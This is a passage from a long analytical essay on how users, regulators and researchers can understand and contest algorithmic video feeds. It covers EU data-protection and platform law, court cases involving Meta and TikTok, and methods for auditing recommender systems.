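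The survey described the feed without personalisation as content "presented randomly". This may have put off people who would be happy with posts in date order, or with a feed without profiling, which European law requires the largest platforms to offer. On the other hand, Starke and colleagues measured intentions, and people often don't change the settings they intend to change. The survey is also weak evidence of demand for corrections, because someone can like personalisation and still want to fix its mistakes.

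Germans were the most inclined to refuse personalisation and Brazilians the least. People were more likely to refuse it if they knew more about how recommendation works, worried more about privacy, or had a lower opinion of automatic recommendations. Someone who has never noticed that software selects her videos is unlikely to look for a way to correct it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues studied more detailed controls in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (CHI 2026), showing 19 people a clickable mock-up of TikTok. It had sliders for how much each type of data should count, a setting to favour recent or older behaviour, and a diary linking people's actions to changes in their feeds. Users could also mix in random videos or save several sets of preferences as "modes", such as one for relaxing.

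On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the transparency of the recommenders they already used at 2.95 on average and that of the mock-up at 4.63. For control, the averages were 2.77 and 4.51. These differences are large, but the mock-up had no working recommender behind it, so participants were comparing products whose failings they knew with features they hadn't seen work. The sample was also small and young, and 12 of the 19 participants were students. Random videos and modes were the most popular features, with seven votes each. Some participants liked learning about themselves from the diary, but five felt watched or defiant, and five complained that they couldn't change anything in it.

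Some participants said that knowing the controls existed made them trust the platform more, even if they never used them or weren't sure they worked. This should worry anyone who wants effective corrections, because it gives a company a reason to add controls whether or not they change the feed. One participant also noticed that having so many options made her think less about whether the company was selling her data.

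### Whether correction leaves the work to users

Critics can object that these controls make users responsible for a problem the company created. The woman would have to find the settings, understand them, and keep using them when she is tired and unhappy. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American YouTube users, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed, and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". One of Mozilla's participants complained of having to "routinely" prune unwanted videos. Those who most need protection may also be the least likely to ask for it. Five of Wu and colleagues' participants said designers and regulators should take the initiative, and one compared them to adults looking after children.

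That comparison goes too far, since the woman is an adult and only she knows that her sister is getting divorced or that she slept through a video. But the objection holds for many existing controls, which require constant effort and guarantee very little. Lasting corrections take considerably less effort, because an edit she makes once at lunchtime still applies at 1 a.m. and she doesn't have to press the same button every night.

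In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three versions of a tool for shaping their feeds on the social network Bluesky, each with more controls than the last. The versions with more controls didn't necessarily feel like more effort. Being able to check and repair the results mattered more than the number of controls. Ten willing testers can't represent all users, but the finding suggests a simple improvement. A week after a user removes a topic, the app could report how many matching videos it had shown her before and after the change.

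Easier controls still wouldn't answer the whole objection, because a company could point to them whenever anyone complained about its defaults. It could tell the woman that she could have removed sad videos at any time. That would be a fair reply if the dispute were only over her taste, but not if the ranking rule used people's low moods. She had no way of knowing this, and the rule would still affect everyone who hadn't found the setting.

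Companies can also use individual corrections to improve the system for people who never make any. If 41% of rejected interests come from videos that people viewed without caring about them, Meta has reason to treat viewing as weaker evidence of interest for all its users. If many people remove the same subject late at night, the company should review its default for that hour before others complain. Users would still have to correct what only they can know, but the company should fix mistakes that thousands of them have already reported.

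## What the law lets an individual user demand

A company that lets people edit a list of their interests can also remove that list, unless a law requires the company to keep it. Suppose the woman lives in the European Union and her video app has at least 45 million monthly users there, enough for the European Commission to designate it a very large platform. She can then make demands under two EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online platforms and mostly entitles her to general information about the recommender. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data and lets her ask for information about herself.

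### Objective: the main parameters

Article 27 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must explain in plain language why they suggest certain information, which criteria matter most, and why those criteria matter as much as they do.

To be honest about its ranking, the company behind the woman's app would have to state in its terms that expected watch time counts most, because it wants people to stay longer. But Article 27 doesn't require it to disclose the weights, and the company could write instead that watch time counts most because it helps to find videos people will love. She may suspect that this isn't the real reason, but she can't prove it from what she can see on her phone.

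Article 27 of the DSA refers to information suggested "to the recipient of the service", but it doesn't require platforms to explain an individual user's feed. The explanation it requires goes in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone. The DSA requires individual reasons only for people who post. If the app demotes the man's video about his divorce because it breaks the rules, he is entitled to a statement of reasons and can complain, but the woman who receives the video has neither right.

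Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a user can also ask a company what it uses her data for. The GDPR requires those purposes to be specified and explicit, so "to improve your experience" should not be enough if the company's aim is to lengthen her sessions.

### Evidence: her data and what the company made of them

Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which includes more than her viewing history. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU treated a profile that a company generated itself as something the customer can obtain under this right. By the same reasoning, a stored estimate that the woman was low at 1:20 a.m. would be her personal data. The company must also reply in an intelligible form, so a file of 256 unlabelled numbers should not be enough. But if nobody has worked out what her embedding means, the company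 may have no intelligible answer ready.

Once she has the data, she can ask the company to correct or erase what is wrong. The entry for the forty minutes she slept through is harder to correct, because the company could reply that it is accurate, since the phone did play the video for that long. She would do better to challenge the mistaken inference that she was watching.

Some inferences need a special justification. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data and a few other sensitive categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), these categories can include information that a company has merely inferred, whether or not it is correct. An estimate that the woman is depressed would plausibly qualify, while an estimate that she is having a bad night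 is a harder case. The DSA forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling people with such data, even if they consent, but that ban doesn't cover the videos a platform recommends.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice's ruling concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused her a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had rated her, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

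In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency provided nothing more, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the decision, thought it had done enough. CK went back to court, where an expert proposed giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about the significance and expected consequences of those decisions.

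The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency could not refuse to give one because the system was complex. The agency also had to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the profile that led to the refusal.

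The words "actually applied" would be valuable to users of feeds because they would rule out false explanations, however plausible, such as the one Mousavi and colleagues found TikTok had given one of their accounts.

The Court was less demanding about how much the explanation must reveal. It suggested that an Austrian judge could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation of the kind Freiesleben and colleagues found too weak to overturn a decision. A company might therefore satisfy the law by telling the woman that two fewer sad videos would have changed her feed. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's own view that the information exists mainly so that people can contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless argue that the GDPR as a whole already gives people some rights to stronger evidence. The right to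 see and correct one's data best supports their argument, since a wrong entry can be enough to reverse a decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. Cofone and Strandburg want someone other than the company to make the final decision on secrecy, and EU law now provides that for these explanations. The woman might never see the ranking weights, but an official could check whether the company's explanation matched them. A large recommender would be much harder to check than a credit score, and the authority would need staff able to do it.

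CK's experience is also discouraging, because more than five years after she won in Austria, she was still in court over what the agency had to tell her.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may use such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 thus provides the reviewer that Huang and Grote's definition of contestability leaves to background conditions.

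A feed easily meets Article 22's condition that a decision be made solely by automated means, so the dispute is over whether its effects are significant enough. The EDPB's guidelines cautiously say that a recommendation "cannot be excluded" from Article 22. They point to effects that last, or that substantially change someone's behaviour or choices, and give job and housing recommendations as examples. For targeted advertisements, they also list how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

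By these criteria, showing her a single sad video is not a decision in the legal sense. Showing her depressing videos on sleepless nights for months comes much closer, especially if the system responds to her low mood. The company would reply that it makes thousands of separate, trivial choices, and that she has not lost a job or a home. The EDPB relies on a credit scoring case to show that "decision" is a broad concept, which leaves plenty of room to argue about whether the concept covers feeds.

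In its response to the guidelines, Meta objected that they misapply Article 22 to the ordinary working of recommenders. The objection is reasonable on volume, because if every recommendation counted as a decision, a regular user could demand human review of thousands a month. It is weaker against reviewing a pattern, since one reviewer could examine a month of late-night viewing and change the rule or inference behind the recommendations.

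The harder problem for the woman is that she has to show the feed affects her significantly before she can insist on the explanation, and the explanation might be her only way to show it. She can still ask the company for it, since Article 15(1)(h) guarantees the information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, and the data protection authorities' older guidelines recommend giving it in other cases as good practice. She can also complain to a data protection authority with only her viewing history. The authority can demand whatever information it needs from the company, so she doesn't have to prove the effect first.

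### Channel: the consequences a company expects

No EU rule gives a user the right to know whether a recommended video acts on her interest or her low mood. The closest rule requires companies to disclose the significance and "envisaged consequences" of an automated decision. In guidelines that the Court of Justice has cited, data protection authorities ask companies to add real examples. A credit agency might say that a low score can lead to someone being refused a phone contract, and a video company might say that people with the user's viewing pattern tend to stay up later.

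The duty to disclose "envisaged" consequences also gives companies a reason not to investigate. If a company hasn't investigated and doesn't know that sad videos lower a user's mood, it has no such consequence to disclose. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks to users' well-being, and in July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faulted Meta's assessment. But these assessments concern users in general, and an individual user can't demand one about herself.

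### The right to a feed without profiling

A user who isn't satisfied with the answers can leave the personalised feed. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as interests and behaviour. Where a platform offers several versions, Article 27(3) requires a control for switching between them that is easy to reach from the feed.

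On this setting, the app might show her whatever is popular in her country. It would no longer respond to her low mood, but it would also stop using her interest in cooking, and it could still show her a sad video if that video was popular. She would not learn what the system had inferred about her.

The EDPB's reading would make the switch more useful. The EDPB says a platform should present the options equally on first use and start profiling only if the person chooses it. While the option without profiling is on, the platform may not collect data to profile her later, even if she switches several times a day. The woman who asked the company not to count her late-night watching could get close to what she wanted by turning profiling off at midnight and back on at breakfast. However, the guidelines are a consultation version, and Meta argues that neither law contains these requirements.

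The main court case so far concerns whether people can use the switch at all. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the switch and kept returning people to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely for the group. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts the court's finding that users do not choose profiling again by moving to another part of the app. The court also held that making users repeat their choice each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they change sections or reopen the app, and to make the switch easier to reach in several places.

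Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though some 4% of users did not get them until mid-March. Meta had already appealed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, penalties would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, which the judges thought too weak an incentive for a company as rich as Meta.

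The appeal judges never reviewed the finding that Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta withdrew its challenge to that finding shortly before the hearing. Meta still disputes the finding and has said it will contest it in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had yet to rule at the end of July, according to Fabbri. For now, the finding rests on one lower-court ruling in urgent proceedings, and the changes cover only the Netherlands.

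Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta removes useful functions from the feed when people turn profiling off. The appeal judges did not consider this, because the group had not tied it to a specific demand. The question matters because a platform that must offer an alternative can still discourage people from using it by making it worse.

Elsewhere in the EU, the outcome depends largely on Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and three partners complained to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of an Irish user. EDRi, the European digital-rights network that joined the complaint, notes in *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) that the regulator took more than a year to act. On 5 May 2026 the regulator opened two investigations into Meta's compliance with Article 27(3) and the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces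 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). If it finds a breach, Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Carolan, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, 2026).

Meta denies any breach. In the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*, a spokesperson said the company announced a feed without profiling in 2023. That shows the option exists, but the complaint is that people can't easily find or keep it.

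These cases required organisations with lawyers. Bits of Freedom asked for its full legal costs in the appeal, but the court awarded it €4,697 for the main appeal and an earlier application. An ordinary user would be unwise to start such a case alone, although she benefits if someone else wins it.

### What Brussels may change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. A position paper by EDRi (2026), which opposes the changes, describes two that would affect the woman. Article 22, which now bans automated decisions with some exceptions, would instead allow them under certain conditions. Companies could also refuse, delay or charge for data requests they considered abusive or excessive, which might include repeated requests to know what an app had inferred about her.

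The member states have resisted at least part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the European Parliament's position in February, after which the institutions still have to negotiate, so Articles 15 and 22 remain unchanged.

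The Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban every business that deals with consumers online from using manipulative interfaces, and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says the proposal also covers addictive design.

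The proposal's definition of vulnerability could matter to the woman. Besides age and disability, it includes a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A bereavement might qualify, but a bad night probably wouldn't. The Commission had considered a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but the article on such advertisements covers only minors and sensitive data. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, so she can't rely on any of it.

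### China and California

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, give users more on paper in some respects. Providers must publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their recommenders. They must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a simple way to switch recommendations off. They must also let people choose or delete the tags used to target them. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the provider must explain it. Providers must also have a complaints channel, with a time limit for replies.

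The woman could explicitly ask for the feed's purpose and delete a tag such as "sad videos", but deleting the tag would achieve little if her embedding stayed the same. The rules also forbid designs that lead users into addiction, but they require providers to promote "mainstream" values, and providers able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. The rules might well reduce the number of sad videos she sees, but for reasons she has no say in. Their text alone doesn't show how well companies comply.

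In the United States, state laws on feeds have to survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. California passed a law in 2024 that stops platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. It wouldn't help the woman, who is an adult, and it protects minors without entitling them to an explanation.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that California's law restricts platforms' speech. The US Supreme Court had held in another NetChoice case in 2024 that a platform can be exercising protected speech when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But it left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the law's feed rules as a whole, partly because the answer depends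 on how each company's feed works. Individual companies could still bring their own challenges.

To claim an editor's protection, a company needs to show that its ranking expresses its own judgment about what people should see. That would make it harder for the company to tell the woman that the feed merely reflects what she wants.

Disclosure rules also face First Amendment challenges. A 2022 California law made large platforms report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 the same appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give opinions on contested issues. California later agreed not to enforce them. A rule requiring platforms to publish how much weight their recommendation systems give to watch time might survive, since that is a fact about the product, but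 companies would probably challenge it too.

### What she could ask for now

In the EU, the woman's best first step is a single request under Article 15. She could ask for the log of the night she fell asleep, any interests or moods the company has inferred, and the purposes for which it uses them. She could also say that months of sad videos have affected her seriously, and ask for the logic behind the recommendations and their expected consequences. The company normally has a month to reply, and she can turn profiling off in the meantime.

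She should compare the reply with her own records. Suppose the company writes that she gets sad videos because she liked similar ones, but the log shows that she never pressed "like". Much like CK, she would then have an explanation that doesn't fit the facts, and she could take the mismatch to her data protection authority. The table shows what she could get from each rule, assuming for the Chinese and Californian rows that she lives in China or California.

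| Rule | Channel | Evidence | Objective | System in general or her own case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Nothing | The kinds of data that matter most | The main criteria, such as watch time, and reasons for their importance | System |
| DSA, Article 38 | Nothing | No information, but a feed that doesn't use her profile | Nothing | Her own feed, without reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15: access to data | Nothing | Her viewing log and stored inferences | The purposes for which the company uses her data | Her own case |
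| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22, if months of sad videos count as a decision | The consequences the company expects | Which of her data it used, and how | The principles it actually applied | Her own case, usually with a right to human review |
| China's 2022 rules | Nothing specific | Tags she can choose or delete | The purposes of the recommender | Mostly the system, with an explanation of her own case if the effect is major |
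| California's law on minors' feeds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Neither, because she is an adult |

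## Audits, researcher access and the right to probe a system

The woman can ask for her own viewing log but not for anyone else's. From one log she can't tell whether the app shows sad videos at 1 a.m. to everybody, to everybody who stays up late, or only to people who behave as she does. Outsiders can find out by comparing many people's feeds, and if they can change what people see, they can also measure the effects of what is shown.

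### Ways of looking in from outside

The cheapest method is a test account. Researchers script its behaviour and record the videos it receives, as Amnesty International did with its three accounts posing as French teenagers. If two accounts differ in only one respect, researchers can attribute any consistent difference between their feeds to it. An account that likes cooking videos but lingers on sad ones would also give a clue to the system's objective, because the theme that comes to dominate its feed probably shows whether the system gives more weight to likes or to viewing time.

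Scripted accounts don't behave quite like people, so some audits use real histories donated by volunteers, as nearly 900 TikTok users did for the Washington Post. These records show what happens to people and how often, but not what the same people would have seen if they had behaved differently.

Some browser tools reorder a platform's ranked posts before the person sees them, so researchers can run a randomised experiment without asking the company. If the company helps, researchers can change the ranking itself for very large numbers of people. An inspector inside the company can read the weights, rerun recommendations and find out what managers were trying to achieve.

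| Method | Channel | Evidence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Nothing, since a script has no moods | Which actions change the feed | A clue, when two signals conflict |
| Donated data | Little, unless donors also report their moods | What people tend to do before a theme takes over | Little |
| Browser tools that reorder a feed | How seeing more or less of something affects people | Nothing | Nothing |
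| Experiments with company help | The same, for many more people | What happens when the system ignores an input | What the company loses by changing the ranking |
| Internal models and documents | Only what the company has already tested | Inputs and stored inferences | Metrics, weights and the reasons for them |

Even the experiments give only the total effect on what people do or feel. To separate the role of low mood from that of interest, researchers would also have to measure the mediator, the variable through which the effect occurs.

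### When a narrow feed is what the user wants

A feed full of sad videos doesn't prove that the software is at fault. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. An audit that only measures how varied the recommendations are would not distinguish this user from someone who can't get the app to show anything else. Akpinar and colleagues therefore ask what the system would have recommended if the data had been different.

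They write A(D, τ) for the system's next recommendation, where D is the data from all users on which it was trained and τ is one user's history. Their first measure, which they take from earlier work, is how far a user could bring about a particular recommendation k by changing her own history:

Reachability of k = the maximum, over permitted histories w, of P(A(D′, w) = k)

A permitted history differs from the user's real one in at most B entries, and D′ is the training data with the edited history in place of the real one. Suppose B is 3 and a cooking video has a 1% chance of being her next recommendation. If the best three changes she could make to her history would raise that chance to 6%, the video's reachability is 6%.

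The woman wants to get away from sad videos, so an auditor could adapt the measure to find the lowest chance of being shown one that she could achieve with three changes. If that chance were still 50%, she would have little control over the feed, whatever her tastes.

The second measure, stability, concerns how much other people can change her feed:

Stability = the maximum, over permitted data sets D′, of d(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ))

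Here D′ differs from D in the records of at most B other users, and d is the distance between two recommendations. Confusingly, a high value means the system is unstable. Someone has to choose d, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that replacing one dog video with another may hardly count as a change, while replacing it with a political video does. If a few strangers can drastically alter a user's feed, a small organised group could exploit this.

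*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that more randomness in the recommendations increased users' power over their own feeds, but also other users' power over those feeds. A simple model that multiplies embeddings gave users more reachability than a recurrent neural network did, which suggests that more complex models may leave people less control in some respects. However, a little randomness gives every video some chance of appearing, whatever the user does. Auditors should therefore subtract a video's present chance from the best chance the user could achieve, so that they don't mistake luck for control.

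Akpinar and colleagues assume only that the auditor can query the system, not see inside it. That assumption is realistic for reachability, which test accounts can approximate. But measuring stability requires retraining the system on altered data, which no outsider can do to TikTok. Both measures also cover a single recommendation, whereas a feed changes a little with every video a user watches.

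### Experiments on live feeds

In an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder 1,256 volunteers' X feeds as they loaded. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and the extension moved these up for some randomly chosen volunteers and down for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two points warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended up about two points colder. Seeing more of them also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

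Two points is a small change, but it came from ten days of modest reordering. The researchers didn't need X's permission. The result concerns how such posts affect the people who see them. Users can't learn from it why X recommends those posts, including what evidence it uses and what objective it pursues.

Someone could run a similar trial on sad videos by moving them down the feed after midnight for a random half of volunteers, then asking all the volunteers how they felt. The trial would be hard to run because most people watch short videos in phone apps, where browser extensions don't work and outsiders can't easily reorder the feed.

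Companies can remove that obstacle, but they keep some control over the research. Around the 2020 American election, Meta let Andrew Guess and colleagues switch randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to posts in date order for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ordinary ranking during the study, so the comparison group had an unusual feed. The academics had randomised properly, but Meta still controlled the feed used for comparison.

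### What the largest platforms owe regulators and researchers

The DSA gives outsiders some access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

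Under Article 37, an independent firm must audit each platform every year at the platform's expense. Its opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform has a month to say how it will respond to any criticism. The audit covers the duty to describe a recommender's main parameters, so an auditor could check whether the description in the terms and conditions matches the ranking rule, which a user can't do from her phone.

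Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to platforms' data. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Researchers who meet certain conditions can study publicly accessible data. Since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. They apply through a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can protect the data. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

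The rules list data used to personalise recommendations and the results of a company's own experiments as examples of what researchers may request. The experimental results could be more valuable. If a video company has tested the effect of showing fewer sad videos at night, researchers could learn what happened without experimenting on anyone again. However, the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so the woman can't use Article 40 to investigate her own case.

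Researchers have had difficulty getting even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that access to it didn't really work at TikTok and other platforms, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* ("European Commission considers TikTok feed harmful"). On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, for instance by forbidding them in its terms of service to collect public data automatically. The decision came two years after the investigation opened. A researcher with a three-year grant can't wait that long for data, so the fine may help later projects more than the ones X obstructed.

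### The case against TikTok

TikTok has faced the most direct challenge to a recommender's effects. On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling "rewards" people with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means. In July the Commission criticised TikTok's protection of minors in a second set of preliminary findings.

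The third set, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says it can harm vulnerable adults as well as minors. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists they knew of no regulator in the world that had taken such action before.

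Martin reports that the investigators, advised by mental health specialists and experts in system design, examined about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal records. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their complaint was about repetition. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

The Commission accuses TikTok of assessing the risk badly and doing too little about it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, which calls the problem "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepts that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm people even if each video is allowed. But it gives a single rating to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes risks such as dangerous challenges. It rates the category medium-high before its safeguards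 and medium after them. For adults, it says that harm may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which makes the harm sound like the users' own doing.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. Isola notes that the report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok allows. To support the lower rating, the report cites removals of videos that break TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removal figures don't measure whether it works. The report also counts how many people adopt user controls but doesn't show what effect the controls have. A better measure of dispersion would be the length of the runs. If users who get sad videos received an average of 12 in a row before TikTok introduced dispersion and 4 afterwards, that would be some evidence that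 it worked.

The Commission thinks it doesn't work. According to Martin, the Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. The button worked better for Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts, but both findings can be true if it works well until someone lingers on the subject again.

Cunningham (2026), in *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes the Commission's explanation that when people repeatedly watch potentially triggering videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. This is very close to the woman's objection. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, and make its controls easier to reach. Ströbele Romero adds that TikTok would have to test its recommender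 regularly.

TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform is built (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said that users already have direct and intuitive control. None of the three sets of findings is final. TikTok can examine and answer the Commission's evidence, and the proceedings have no fixed deadlines. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, though the Commission says it would rather have the problem fixed and that TikTok has cooperated so far.

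If TikTok made these changes, the forty minutes the woman slept through would no longer influence her feed, even if nobody corrected the entry. But she still wouldn't know why she got the video of the dog's last day or what the system had concluded about her. The Commission doesn't need to know either, because it is disputing a pattern of exposure and the safeguards against it. For the same reason, it can object to long runs of sad videos without proving whether people watch them out of interest or because they are low.

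The proposed remedy has a drawback for people who never press "like" or type anything. A feed that ignored viewing time would have little information about them until they said what they wanted, and they might find it dull. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, the same reason companies give for hiding their ranking rules. TikTok's right to see the evidence provides some check, but independent researchers can't repeat the tests.

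TikTok may already hold better evidence about these effects than the Commission. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes intended to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the feed caused his death. But a control group of that size would let TikTok measure what its safety changes did, and researchers and regulators have good reason to ask for the results.

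### Explaining a decision and being able to test it

A regulator's case can take years and may never concern a particular person's data. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that individuals also have "evidentiary rights". An applicant told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation, but she can't check the score. To check it, Stewart says, people need to be able to verify the data used, compare their treatment with that of similar people, or test whether different data would have changed the result.

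Stewart analysed 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system got a favourable outcome in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none did so in 1 of 11. Stewart doesn't claim that the evidence caused the difference. A strong case may itself help people obtain evidence, and lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. One person coded all the cases, and the number of cases without access to evidence varies between the paper's tables.

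The cases closest to the woman's are the least convincing. Stewart classifies six American lawsuits against platforms as having full access to evidence, and attributes their failure to Section 230, a law that largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. This classification looks wrong. Courts dismissed *Force v. Facebook*, for example, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, and the Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism law without ruling on Section 230. Stewart's broader point still holds, because plaintiffs can't win, whatever their evidence, if the law recognises no claim.

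Under the proposed right, a person could ask, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, to use a test copy of the system version that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered inputs and see how the result changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring system that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She now has grounds for an appeal, though not proof of discrimination, and the employer has to justify the difference.

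Huang and Grote reach a similar idea from philosophy. A decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and a company can pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own questions to the model a limited number of times. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer private facts about others from the answers. It also means people must choose between testing their most likely suspicions first and spreading their questions widely.

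Some factors matter only in combination. Huang and Grote describe a model that would have given an applicant an interview if the applicant had been a white man, but not if only race or only sex had been different. The number of combinations grows quickly. With five factors that can each be changed or left alone, there are 31 ways of changing at least one, and 50 queries would cover them all. With six factors there are 63, too many for 50 queries to cover.

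### Fifty questions for a feed

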